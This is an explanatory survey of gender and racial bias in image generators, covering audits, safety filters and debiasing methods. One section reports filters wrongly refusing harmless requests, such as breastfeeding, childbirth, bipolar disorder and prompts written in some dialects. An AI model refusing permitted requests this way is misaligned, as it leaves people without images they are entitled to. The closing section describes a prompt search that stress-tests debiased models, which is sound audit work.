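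The operator chooses a type of request, such as "successful business leader", and sets the longest acceptable gap between appearances of each group. With four racial groups and a limit of 50 images, for example, each group has a counter that starts at 50. After every relevant image, the counter for the group shown returns to 50 and the other counters drop by one. The program ignores unrelated requests and prompts that already specify a group.

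The program specifies a group in the prompt when there are just enough images left to include every group still due. In the paper's example, the generator draws 47 Asian business leaders in a row, which leaves three images for the three missing groups. The program then asks for a Caucasian leader, a Latino leader and an African American leader in the next three prompts.

Cheng and colleagues argue that no group will miss its limit if the limit is larger than the number of groups and every component works correctly. This requires a language model to recognise which prompts are relevant and the generator to follow every added instruction. Generators don't always follow instructions. Naik and Nushi, for example, got some images of men when they asked for female police officers. If three groups must all appear in the next three images, a single failure makes one of them miss its limit.

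The method also guarantees only that each group keeps reappearing, not that groups appear equally often. A group that appears at least once in every 50 images has a share of at least 2%, so three groups could have 2% each while the fourth has 94%. With two genders, a limit of 5 guarantees only 20% women, the share the invented generator already produces, while a limit of 3 would guarantee a third. Smith and colleagues list the method among the clearest examples of threshold fairness because it has a definite minimum, but the operator can set that minimum very low. The counters are shared by all users of a service, so someone who requests four images may still see only one group.

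The researchers tested ChatGPT with DALL·E 3 and GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, in sequences of at least 40 images. Without any intervention, images of successful business leaders would have met a limit of about 5 for gender. Images of poor people would have needed a limit of 13 to 20, because few of them showed women. The paper also prints a row of GLM-4's images of overweight people produced with the intervention. The row is clearly more varied than the images from before, which nearly all showed White people. The paper gives no counts for this comparison, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

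### Prompts that safety filters refuse

Safety filters can block a request before the generator runs. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) tested five generators with 161 prompts each, most of them for realistic portraits of people who may face stigma. Moderation affected 24% of the 805 attempts. Most often the filter rejected the prompt, but sometimes it withheld the finished image. DALL·E 3, which they used through Microsoft's Bing, also returned black screens, blurred pictures or fewer than the usual four images.

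The generators often refused or mishandled prompts about health and women's bodies. Four of the five refused "a breastfeeding baby". Only DALL·E 3 drew "a person giving birth", and it did so incorrectly. Four also refused "a pole-dancer", though all five accepted "mafia boss" and "assassin". At least one generator blocked "an obese person" and "a person with severe acne".

Riccio and colleagues tried each prompt only once per generator, and subjects such as a pole dancer and a mafia boss differ in more than their likely gender. The audit therefore shows which subjects the filters blocked, but can't isolate the effect of gender. The Intercept (2023) reported a similar case a year earlier, when DALL·E 2 and Midjourney blocked a journalist's request for a picture of abortion pills in the style of Matisse.

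Refusals also affect people with disabilities. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports one case in which a generator refused to draw "a person with bipolar disorder", but a single example doesn't show how often such refusals happen. The 25 disabled people in the study's eight focus groups also found that generators kept returning the same reductive image of each disability.

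The largest gender gap comes from a test of written answers. In *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o*, Balestri (2024) sent the model four sexual or violent requests about men and four matching ones about women, 30 times each. The model answered 56% of the requests about men and 7% of those about women. In a separate image test, it refused to add either male or female nudity, so there was no gender gap. In a 2026 audit, Balestri says that similar asymmetries appear in images, which goes further than the 2024 image test supports. A follow-up, *Gender and content bias in Large Language Models* (2025), found that Google's Gemini 2.0 treated men and women more evenly but was also more likely to produce harmful content.

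A filter can block a harmless request because of the dialect it is written in. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless image descriptions in five dialects of English. NSFW-T, an open prompt filter, wrongly flagged 16% of the originals, 32% of the versions in African American English and 44% of those in Chicano English. The filter blocks anything that scores above 0.5 for toxicity. One description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 in standard American English and 0.69 in African American English.

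Unfamiliar spelling alone didn't explain the gap. Kim and colleagues also tested random typos that changed the text about as much as a dialect did, as measured by CLIP, and the filter responded differently to the typos than to the dialects. Not every dialect raised the error rate. Indian English had almost the same rate as standard English, and Jamaican English had about half that rate. OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the standard prompts, so an auditor has to test the filter a product actually uses.

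Retraining the filter on equal amounts of each dialect removed the gap. When dialect examples were scarce, the simpler method of drawing them more often during training worked nearly as well. Most of the benefit came from balancing the dialects in training, and a more complex training method aimed at the worst-served group added little.

The language of a prompt can have a similar effect. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* reports 40 unexplained refusals in a test of three generators, almost all for prompts in German.

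An uneven filter can also protect one group too little. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found that an image model from Meta was less likely to refuse sexualised requests about Black girls than about White or Asian girls. Lowering every refusal rate to match the lowest would let more of these requests through. Auditors should measure harmless requests that are wrongly blocked separately from harmful requests that get through.

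### Images that safety filters withhold

Filters that check finished images have tended to treat pictures of women more strictly than pictures of men. The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) found that AI tools rated photographs of women as more sexually suggestive than comparable photographs of men. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three common classifiers for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. The classifiers also made more errors on younger and lighter-skinned people. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), two of three classifiers wrongly flagged significantly more artworks showing women than artworks showing men.

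Zawadzka and Głomb (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, compared older classifiers with vision-language models that explain their decisions in writing. The filters varied widely in strictness, and the newer ones were not all biased against the same gender. Replacing an old classifier with a newer model may therefore reduce the bias against women or create a bias against men.

The generator can also contribute to the difference. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) describes generated women who often show more skin than the prompt called for. Even a filter that applied its nudity rule perfectly would block more images of women from such a generator. To separate this effect from classifier error, an auditor needs people to judge the blocked images against the written rule. Few outsiders can do that with a commercial product, because it doesn't release the images it blocks.

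For ordinary occupations, blocking probably has little effect on the count. If a filter blocked 10% of the images of women and 2% of the images of men in the invented audit, the share of women among the remaining images would fall only from 20% to 18.7%. To halve the share to 10%, the filter would have to block more than half of the images of women and none of the images of men. Unequal blocking does more harm when it stops people from getting any picture of breastfeeding or bipolar disorder.

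### How filtering the training data removed women

Developers also filter a generator's training images, which can change the people it depicts in response to harmless prompts. Before training DALL·E 2, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all such images, accepting many false positives. They removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were neither violent nor sexual.

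To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on the full collection and one on the filtered collection. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men. In the collection's captions, the word "woman" appeared 14% less often after filtering and "man" 6% less often. OpenAI suggested two possible reasons, that the collection showed women in more sexualised contexts and that the classifiers might be biased. It later gave the same reasons in its system card for DALL·E 3.

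The overall loss of captions looks too small to explain the result for "a ceo". If the two words had been equally common, filtering would have reduced the share for "woman" only from 50% to about 48%. The filter may have removed more women from business pictures in particular, or the generator may have exaggerated a small change. OpenAI's figures don't show which explanation is correct.

OpenAI repaired the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more influence in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full collection or the filtered one, and used the guess to set a weight:

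weight = P(full collection | image) / P(filtered collection | image)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the full collection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts four times. Pictures that resemble the ones the filter removed get high weights, so they stand in for the missing images. OpenAI kept this classifier simple because a more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad types of picture that the filter had made rarer.

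After reweighting, the changes in how often "woman" and "man" appeared shrank to about 1%, one up and the other down. After further training on the weighted pictures, the filtered generator behaved much more like the unfiltered one. But the unfiltered generator already drew more men than women as chief executives, and reweighting was designed only to restore the original balance.

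## Comparing how women and men are drawn when the counts are equal

An operator can set the ratio of women to men by naming a gender in every prompt. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) describes a set of images made this way. Its team first gave Midjourney two prompts for each of 67 occupations without naming a gender, and 73.9% of the images showed men. For the published set, they asked for one woman and one man in each of 64 occupations. That set is half women "by construction", so its distance from parity is zero and its entropy is perfect. Both scores measure only the counts, so they would be the same if every man were operating a machine and every woman were posing next to one.

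The auditor can still count how often the generator draws the opposite gender from the one requested. Naik and Nushi found that DALL·E 2 did this in 5% of images, and newer generators do it less often. The homogeneity gap would show whether the women look unusually alike, but not what they are doing. To find depiction bias, the auditor has to compare the women with the men feature by feature.

### One seed, one occupation, two genders

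The simplest comparison sorts finished images by perceived gender. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) reports that in 602 images from DALL·E 3 and Ideogram, 72.9% of the 192 women smiled, compared with 29.5% of the 410 men. Some of that gap could come from showing women and men in different jobs. For example, a generator might make every receptionist smile and no electrician, regardless of gender. If 80 of 100 receptionists are women and 80 of 100 electricians are men, then 80% of the women and 20% of the men smile.

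A paired test avoids this problem. The auditor writes two prompts that differ in one word, such as "a man working as an engineer" and "a woman working as an engineer", and runs both with the same seed and settings, so only the gender word can cause a difference between the images. For any feature, such as performing a task, the result is

gap = *b* − *c*, with a 95% margin of about ±1.96 √([*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / *n*)

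Here *b* is the share of pairs in which only the woman shows the feature, *c* is the share in which only the man does, and *n* is the number of pairs.

Suppose an auditor draws 100 pairs for the invented occupation. Both figures are working in 40 pairs, only the man in 30, only the woman in 10, and neither in 20. Women are therefore working in 50% of the pairs and men in 70%, a gap of −20 points, give or take 12, even though the batch contains 100 of each.

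### Smiles, objects and senior roles

The first audits of this kind looked mostly at faces and clothes. In *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023), Sun and colleagues analysed 15,300 DALL·E 2 images of 153 occupations. Women smiled and lowered their heads more often than men, especially in female-dominated occupations, and the differences were larger than in Google Images. In *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues specified gender in the prompt and compared the resulting images on a fixed list of attributes.

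Weinmann and colleagues also specified gender in their prompts, generating 384 portraits of "a man" and 384 of "a woman". The men's faces filled 13% of the picture on average and the women's 10%, a difference that earlier research links to how competent a person seems. Counting smiles didn't help compare the genders, because every figure from DALL·E 3 smiled and almost none from Midjourney did. When the team measured the curve of the lips instead, they found that women smiled more broadly than men in both generators that drew smiles. Midjourney showed no gender difference in head tilt, and Stable Diffusion XL showed none in face size. An auditor who measured only one of these cues could miss a bias in another.

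The gender word also changes things far from the face. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, made about 73,000 sets of three prompts that differed only in the gender word, such as "person", "woman" and "man". They ran each set from a shared seed on three early versions of Stable Diffusion. Images for "person" resembled those for "man" more than those for "woman" in every version. In most of their datasets, objects named in the prompt appeared at similar rates for both genders, but objects the generator added by itself did not. The team scored each object by the fraction of its appearances that came from prompts about men:

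| Object, in Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Fraction from prompts about men |
|---|---|
| Baseball team | 0.91 |
| Golfer | 0.86 |
| Child | 0.31 |
| Meal | 0.25 |
| Family | 0.11 |

Equal counts can also hide who gets which role within a picture. Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, asked DALL·E 3 for two people, for example a CEO on the left and an assistant on the right, without specifying either person's gender. Their score is the percentage of figures that match the stereotype minus the percentage that don't. The score for people drawn alone implies that only 35% of the figures in stereotypically male jobs were men. In the two-person scenes, 75% of the figures in those jobs were men, and 73% of the figures in stereotypically female jobs were women. Overall, women made up about 49% of the figures in these scenes.

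The pattern was weaker when the two roles differed in rank within one line of work. Men held about 60% of the senior roles and women about 59% of the junior ones. Adding the clause "irrespective of their gender" changed the score from 19 to −11, so slightly more than half of the figures now went against the stereotype. Wan and Chang had more success with FairCritic, in which a vision-language model reviews a batch of images and writes guidelines for the next batch. The score for rank fell to 5, although women still held about 56% of the junior roles.

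### Building a list of features from the images

All these researchers chose in advance what to look for. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty and colleagues instead worked out what to look for from the images themselves. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ on 20 occupations, from electricians (2.9% women in the US workforce) to hairdressers (92.1%). For each occupation and generator, they generated 50 pairs of images with the prompt "A realistic photograph of a [man or woman] working as [occupation]". Their audit method, POSE, has four steps.

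1. **Describe each image.** Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model, describes the activity, gaze, expression, body, framing, clothes, grooming and objects. Its instructions tell it to write "the person" and never to infer gender, age, race, competence or status.
2. **Group the phrases.** A program clusters phrases with similar meanings into concepts, but keeps opposites such as "holding a tool" and "not holding a tool" apart. Concepts that are too rare drop out, which leaves between 533 and 599 per generator. The team fixes this list before comparing the genders, so it can't pick concepts because their gaps look large.
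3. **Check every concept.** An open description may leave something out, so Gemini then answers yes or no for each concept in each image. Separate programs detect objects, locate wrists and heads, and estimate age.
4. **Sort the concepts into layers.** Structure covers activity, gaze, posture, framing and objects. Presentation covers expression, clothes and jewellery. Marking covers hair length, facial hair and cosmetics, which the team doesn't count as bias because they show that the generator followed the request.

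The instructions keep gender out of Gemini's wording, but the figure is still visible in the image, so Gemini might describe the same stance as posing more readily when a woman takes it. The team therefore compared Gemini's answers with those of the other programs. The answers agreed on whether the figure was holding an object in 81% of images, with a kappa of 0.49, which is only moderate agreement. No human raters checked the labels.

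### Separating the role from the gender

A generator might draw women differently in every setting, or only at work. To tell the two apart, Chakraborty and colleagues also drew 50 portraits of men and 50 of women with no occupation in the prompt, and subtracted one gap from the other:

role-specific gap = gap with the occupation − gap without it

Subtracting the gap between women and men in plain portraits from the gap in portraits of a given occupation is called a difference-in-differences. If women smile 20 percentage points more often than men in plain portraits and 35 points more often as engineers, the role accounts for 15 points. The subtraction can also show that a gap disappears in portraits of people at work. Women had bare shoulders about 60 points more often than men in plain portraits, but the difference vanished when the portraits showed work clothes.

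The team concludes that the posture gap comes from the role, because it is absent from plain portraits. For activity, the test partly guarantees this conclusion, because a person in a plain portrait has no task to perform, so neither gender can be shown performing one. The comparison is more informative for smiles, jewellery and age, which can differ in both settings.

### Who does the work, and who looks younger

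In all four generators, women were less often performing a task and more often idle, posing or framed as if for a portrait. Men more often held the tools of the job, such as a hose, mop or gavel. They also wore watches and glasses more often, though these were never in the prompts. Women smiled more and furrowed their brows less. The pattern rarely reversed, even in the 20 occupations where most workers are women. In 18 of those, PixArt-Σ showed the man doing the work.

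Women also looked down at their work less often than men. This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who found that women lowered their heads more. The setting may explain the difference, because a lowered head can look deferential in a portrait but shows concentration at a workbench. Counting every lowered head as a sign of subordination would misclassify the men who are working.

The direction of these gaps is better established than their size. The team had a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, answer the same questions about a sample of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its answers matched Gemini's on the direction of every key gap, but the sizes differed. Women were performing a task 6 points less often than men according to Gemini's answers, and 19 points less often according to Claude's. The paper sums up its findings with John Berger's line "Men act and women appear", which describes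 a tendency across many pairs and does not hold for every one.

The posture and activity of women and men differed most in occupations where women are rare. The correlation between the share of women in the workforce and the combined structural gap ranged from −0.40 to −0.65, and was significant for three of the four generators. The occupations with the largest gaps varied by generator. The rankings from any two generators had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.45, so an auditor can't use one generator's results to predict another's.

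Age was the most consistent difference. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of generator and occupation, and the average gap ranged from 1.8 years in one generator to 9.1 in PixArt-Σ. The gap also appeared in plain portraits, so the job can't be its only cause. In three generators, the gap was wider in better-paid jobs, such as doctor and lawyer. PixArt-Σ showed no link with pay, and its female janitors looked 23.7 years younger than its male ones. A program estimated all these ages, and if it tends to underestimate women's ages, for example because of make-up, the true gaps are smaller.

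### Six remedies on the same task

Fixing this kind of bias requires changing how the person appears without changing the gender the user asked for. This is difficult because generators determine both at about the same time. In three of the four generators, most of the final difference in layout between the man's and the woman's images was present after about 11–12% of the denoising steps. In PixArt-Σ, this took about 25%. When the researchers used one gender's prompt for the early steps and then switched to the other, the second gender appeared in only 50% of FLUX.1's images and 81% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's.

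Chakraborty and colleagues propose a method that follows neither gender at first, which they call Early Attribute Marginalization. During the early steps, the generator uses

shared estimate = ½ × estimate for "man" + ½ × estimate for "woman"

and then follows the requested prompt alone. Both images in a pair can develop a similar layout before either becomes a man or a woman. The method needs no further training and takes about 1.2 times as much computation. The team compared it with five others on 50 new pairs per occupation.

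| Remedy | What it does | Role-specific structural gap removed | Images with the requested gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | Appends a fairness sentence to the prompt | 14–18% | 97–99.7% |
| BiasMap (Stable Diffusion 2.0 only) | Acts on the links between words and image regions | 9% | 93% |
| Prompt queuing | Starts with the neutral prompt | 31–39% | 89–91% |
| Attribute switching | Starts with one fixed gender | 37–45% | 76–82% |
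| Fair Diffusion | Steers away from listed concepts | From 29% removed to 29% added | 95–99% |
| Early averaging | Starts with the average of both genders | 58–72% | 95–100% |

The added instruction is the only one of these methods that an operator can use without access to the generator's internals, and it left more than four fifths of the gap. The two methods that start with a single prompt removed more of the gap, but their images often no longer showed the person the user had requested.

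Chakraborty and colleagues gave Fair Diffusion up to four concepts per occupation, taken from POSE's findings, and used it to steer images of each gender away from the stereotype. It sometimes overcorrected. In one pair of janitors from Stable Diffusion 2.0, the woman mopped while the man stood idle. Chakraborty and colleagues, who also developed early averaging, had to adapt Fair Diffusion's published settings for the newer generators, so other settings might have produced better results.

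### How a signed score hides a reversal

Fair Diffusion also got the best result of any remedy on one of the paper's scores. This score is positive when the woman in a pair looks more like the generator's typical woman than the man does, and negative when the reverse is true. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, Fair Diffusion reduced the score from 0.42 to 0.02, just ahead of early averaging at 0.03. But the role-specific gap grew to 129% of its original size.

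The score keeps the plus and minus signs, so reversed gaps cancel the remaining ones, just as opposite skews cancel when an auditor pools prompts. Counting the significant gaps avoids this cancellation. Among the structural concepts in Stable Diffusion 2.0, Fair Diffusion raised the number of significant gaps from 51 to 189, while early averaging lowered it to 6.

The same caution applies to FairCritic. Wan and Chang report a score of 2 for the occupation scenes after the remedy, but this is an average over many pairs of jobs, so some pairs could still follow the stereotype while others reverse it.

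When the signs are dropped, chance alone keeps the total above zero because positive and negative differences no longer cancel. After early averaging on Stable Diffusion 2.0, 38% of the gap seemed to remain, but chance alone could have produced a figure that large. In the other three generators, the remaining gap was 11 to 20 points above what chance would typically produce. An auditor should therefore report the average size of the gaps next to the size expected by chance, and use the signed figure only to show their direction. The paper's abstract gives a 79–97% reduction in the structural gap from early averaging, but that range comes from the signed score, so 58–72% is safer to quote.

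### What averaging left behind

Early averaging reduced the gaps much less for features that form late in the process. The combined gap in expression, clothes and jewellery fell by 13–28%, and the age gap by 29–40%. Relative to men, women wore jewellery 1 to 5 points more often than before.

The gap in activity between women and men narrowed partly because the generators showed men working less often. Depending on the generator, women were performing a task 3.4 to 10.2 points more often than before, and men 2.2 to 5.8 points less often. In one pair of pilots, both figures were posing. That pair counts as a success if the score measures only the difference between genders, but it might not suit a publisher who wants a picture of a pilot flying. An auditor should therefore report how often each gender is shown working as well as the gap.

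As a side effect, the method changed the perceived skin tone in about half of the pairs, so an operator would have to measure skin tone and race again after using it. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Claude rated 21% of the women as unclear in gender with the method, up from 13% without it, although it never rated a requested woman as a man.

### What this means for prompt rewriting

If an operator randomly adds "female" or "male" to prompts, "a photo of an engineer" becomes the kind of prompt that POSE tested. This rewriting can raise the share of women from 20% to 50%, but the women in the images may still pose, smile and look younger than the men.

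This doesn't show that rewriting causes the gap. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't compare women from prompts that specify gender with women from prompts that leave it open, and the women from open prompts may pose just as often. If they do, rewriting adds images of women with the same bias, but if they pose less often, naming the gender makes the depiction worse. An auditor could find out by generating many images from the neutral prompt, picking out the women, and comparing them with women from the rewritten prompt for the same occupation.

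The findings may also not carry over to the products that most people use. POSE covered four open generators, one English template, binary gender and one person per image. Weinmann and colleagues found differences in the commercial generators DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, but they measured faces in plain portraits rather than people at work. A product's language model may also replace the short prompt with a long description, which could specify the activity before the image model adds its own.

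Wu and colleagues advise users to name the objects they want, because named objects varied little with gender. A prompt rewriter could easily follow this advice by giving every engineer, female or male, a task and a tool, as in "a female engineer adjusting the controls of a lathe". It would have to choose tasks from the same list for both genders, or the language model might give the lathe to the men and a clipboard to the women. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Chakraborty and colleagues tested how much this would reduce the difference in how women and men are drawn.

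## Testing whether a debiased model is still biased

Suppose the operator of the invented generator adds a rewriter that names a woman in half of all requests, and the next audit counts 50 women in 100 images. The image model itself hasn't changed, so it will still draw about 20 women in 100 images for anyone who reaches it without the rewriter, even if the operator calls the generator debiased. *Hidden bias* is bias that a remedy keeps out of the standard test but that reappears when someone bypasses the remedy, changes the prompts or uses another measure.

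The distinction between hiding and removing bias comes from research on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Researchers had measured a word's gender bias by how far its embedding pointed along the direction from "he" to "she". One remedy set that measure to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, and made each of those words equally close to both words in gendered pairs.

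Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that word embeddings kept most of their gender bias after debiasing. They took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly male or female before debiasing and trained a classifier on the debiased embeddings of 1,000 of them. It predicted the original lean of the other 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for the original embeddings and 50% for chance. With a second debiasing method, which trained new embeddings that kept gender in one removable number, accuracy was 96.5%.

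Both debiasing methods changed how close words were to "he" and "she" but hardly changed how close those words were to each other. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The experiment shows that the gender information survived, but not that any particular program uses it. Gonen and Goldberg argue that a program for screening CVs could easily learn to use it.

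### What removal would mean for an image generator

A generator can't do without gender altogether, because it has to draw a woman when someone asks for "a female doctor". Removing the bias means breaking the link between a neutral word such as "doctor" and one gender. An auditor can look for that link in three steps:

1. Withdraw the remedy, run the neutral prompts again and see whether the old shares return.
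2. Put the remedy back and change the prompts, first to new occupations, then to new wordings, styles and settings, and finally to prompts chosen to bring the skew back.
3. Probe the numbers inside the model to see whether they still separate the occupations it used to draw as men from those it used to draw as women.

In the first two steps, people should label a sample of the images, and the auditor should repeat the paired test of how the model draws women and men.

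### Remedies that work inside the generator

Rewriting and filtering leave the image model alone, so it helps to compare them with remedies that don't.

| Remedy | What it changes | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | The user's text | Send the original prompt |
| Output selection | Which images the user sees | Show every image |
| Fair Diffusion | The denoising steps | Turn off the extra guidance |
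| DiffLens | Activity inside the network during generation | Stop rescaling it |
| Fine-tuning towards target shares | The text encoder, through add-on weights | Unload the add-on |
| LightFair | The text encoder, for the later denoising steps | Use the original encoder throughout |
| Unified Concept Editing | Weights that connect words to the picture | Go back to the original model file |

*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) adds a second kind of guidance to the usual one. A lookup table detects words such as "firefighter". For each image, a random draw then decides whether the guidance promotes a female description and suppresses a male one, or the reverse. The operator sets the odds, so the method can aim for 30% women as easily as 50%. In the team's own test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it moved the typical gender share for 150 occupations towards a band of 46–54%. But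 when *LightFair* (2025) compared remedies on the same generator, the average gap between men and women was 0.79 with Fair Diffusion, slightly larger than the 0.73 without it. Researchers often get poor results from rivals' methods, so the real effect may be somewhere between the two findings.

Steering without a target can overshoot badly. Kupssinskü and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion XL away from a list of feminine traits when it drew nurses, and the share of women fell from 99.5% to 13%. When they steered its images of chief executives away from old age, the elderly share fell from 56% to 0.5%, but 96.5% of the executives were still men.

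*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiffLens. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so the method translates the activity in one middle layer into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then calculates how strongly each feature affects a classifier's estimate of gender, and turns the most influential ones up or down during generation. For four occupations in Stable Diffusion, the fairness discrepancy for gender fell from 0.564 to 0.046, roughly from a 90/10 split to 53/47. For race it fell only from 0.558 to 0.401.

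The other three methods change the model's weights. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) trains the generator on its own output. The generator draws a batch of images for one prompt, and a classifier estimates the gender or race of each face. The program works out which images would have to change group to match the target with the least alteration, and training adjusts the text encoder toward those changes. Penalties keep the rest of each picture close to the original. The target can be any set of proportions. With a target of 25% older people, for example, the average across occupations was 24.8%.

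*LightFair* also trains the text encoder, but without drawing images at every step. It adjusts the numbers for "CEO" until they are equally far from the average pictures of a male CEO and a female CEO. The original encoder still guides the first quarter of the denoising to protect image quality. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) calculates new weights from a formula, without gradual training.

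### Withdrawing the remedy

Rewriting and selection fail the first test by design because they don't change the model's stored weights. Fair Diffusion and DiffLens work much deeper in the system but fail for the same reason. The fine-tuned encoder does little better, since its add-on is a separate component that a user can leave out. Only a weight edit becomes part of the model file, though the older file may still be in circulation.

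The test therefore shows more about who is protected than about how well a remedy works. Every copy of a model includes a remedy built into its weights, but a prompt rewriter protects only the people who use the operator's product. Removing a component can also help show where a bias comes from. Park and colleagues deleted the default system prompt and found that it accounted for little of the bias.

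### Changing the prompts

Shen and colleagues trained their remedy on 1,000 occupations, all in the template "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person", and tested it on 50 others. Their score for a prompt is

bias = average, over all pairs of groups, of |share of one group − share of the other|

With two genders, the score is the difference between their shares, so the invented audit scores 0.60. With four racial groups, the worst possible score is 0.50, which occurs when everyone pictured belongs to the same group.

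Training on gender alone lowered the gender score from 0.67 to 0.23, while training on race alone raised it to 0.74. Training on both lowered the gender score to 0.16 and the race score from 0.42 to 0.09. Some of what remains is due to chance, since even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.10 for gender with 60 images per prompt and about 0.06 for race with 80.

The team then tried 40 occupation prompts from real image captions, which varied in style and context, such as an oil painting of a philosopher or a bartender at a named hotel.

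| Test prompts | Gender, before | Gender, after | Race, before | Race, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 new occupations, same template | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 40 prompts with new styles and contexts | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

On the familiar template, debiasing cut both scores by more than three quarters. On the new prompts, it cut the gender score by about half and the race score by less than a quarter. Results varied between prompts, with the gender gap falling from 0.84 to 0.03 for a chef leaning on a table but only from 0.76 to 0.59 for "portrait of a flamenco dancer". For a painting of a woman, the debiased generator produced more Asian women than before but no more Black or Indian women. Shen and colleagues call the generalisation "somewhat limited" and recommend training on a wider range of prompts.

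*LightFair* shows the same pattern. Its gender score fell from 0.73 to 0.30 on prompts that used the standard template, but only from 0.61 to 0.48 on 30 prompts that didn't use it.

The weight edit did worse when the test occupations changed. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* reports each profession's deviation from equal shares, where 0 is perfect balance. The edit reduced the deviation from 0.88 to 0.10 for secretaries and from 0.99 to 0.39 for nurses, but only from 0.38 to 0.33 for cleaners. Shen and colleagues applied the edit using the original paper's 37 occupations, then tested it on their own list of 50, where the average gender score fell only from 0.67 to 0.59.

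Many new remedies are still not tested this way. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, cut the gender score of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 0.85 to 0.26, but they measured this on only six occupations and a single prompt template.

A remedy can also hide bias by producing images that the classifier mislabels. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the denoising network, the gender score was 0.22, almost the same as the 0.23 from fine-tuning the text encoder. But the generator had become better at producing faces that the classifier labeled as one gender and a person would see as the other.

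### Searching for neutral prompts that bring the skew back

Even a varied list of prompts covers very little of what people might type. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, have a program look for the weak spots. A language model, Mistral 7B, writes a prompt about a person piece by piece, with instructions not to mention gender. At each step the program considers 100 possible continuations and keeps the ten that score best on

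score = log P(prompt) + λ × log(average estimated chance that the figure is male)

The first term is high when the language model rates the text as natural. For the second, the generator starts making images from the unfinished prompt, using ten different noise samples, and a simple classifier estimates the emerging figure's gender from the activity in the generator's middle layer. The setting λ sets the weight of the skew relative to natural wording. To search for prompts that produce women, the program uses the probability of a female figure instead. One prompt takes about 2.4 minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

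The team compared the search with three easier sources of prompts. The first was the curated list from Shen and colleagues, which uses the same template as the fine-tuning. For the second, the language model wrote neutral prompts without any guidance. For the third, the team asked it to write prompts that sounded neutral but subtly tilted the images towards one gender. Each source supplied up to 100 prompts, with ten images per prompt. The table gives the share of men in the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from two debiased versions of it.

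| Prompts | Original | Fine-tuned | With DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated occupations | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model, neutral | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model, asked to favour men | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Search for men, λ = 100 | 91% | 76% | 67% |

On the curated prompts, the fine-tuned model looks balanced. The original does too, but only because the occupations it depicts mostly as men and those it depicts mostly as women cancel out. The fine-tuned model produced 59% men on prompts that a language model wrote in a different format without trying to elicit bias. The search raised that to 76%. DiffLens overcorrected on the curated prompts, producing 31% men, and the search raised that to 67%.

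The 76% needs some care because some of the search's prompts break the rules by giving the gender away, for example with a pronoun or a name. The team had a language model check every prompt and threw out those that did. That removed 22% of the search's prompts for the fine-tuned model, compared with 2% of those from the language model asked to favour men. Discarding them is right, since a generator that draws a woman for "her" is only following the prompt. But the high rate suggests that the search tended to produce such clues, and some of the remaining prompts may contain weaker ones. The team's examples for the original model include an engineer in a red dress with a pearl and a doctor who cares about "her patient's well-being".

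With λ at 10, the team did not have to discard any of the prompts for the fine-tuned model, and the share of men was 64%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so this is hard to distinguish from the 59% for unguided prompts. The margins also overlap for the search (76%) and the language model asked to favour men (73%), so the test doesn't show that the search works better than simply asking a language model.

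The search mostly failed to find prompts that skew towards women. On the fine-tuned model it reached only 42% women, compared with 36% for unguided prompts and 51% for the curated list. The remaining skew therefore runs mainly towards men. Some individual prompts did produce mostly women, however, and the search may have missed others.

Unguided prompts from the language model were enough to undo the fine-tuned model's racial balance. On the curated prompts, 28% of figures were White (a category that here includes Middle Eastern and Latino people), close to the 25% target. On the unguided prompts, the White share rose to 48% and the Black share fell from 23% to 13%. The search raised the White share to only about 40%.

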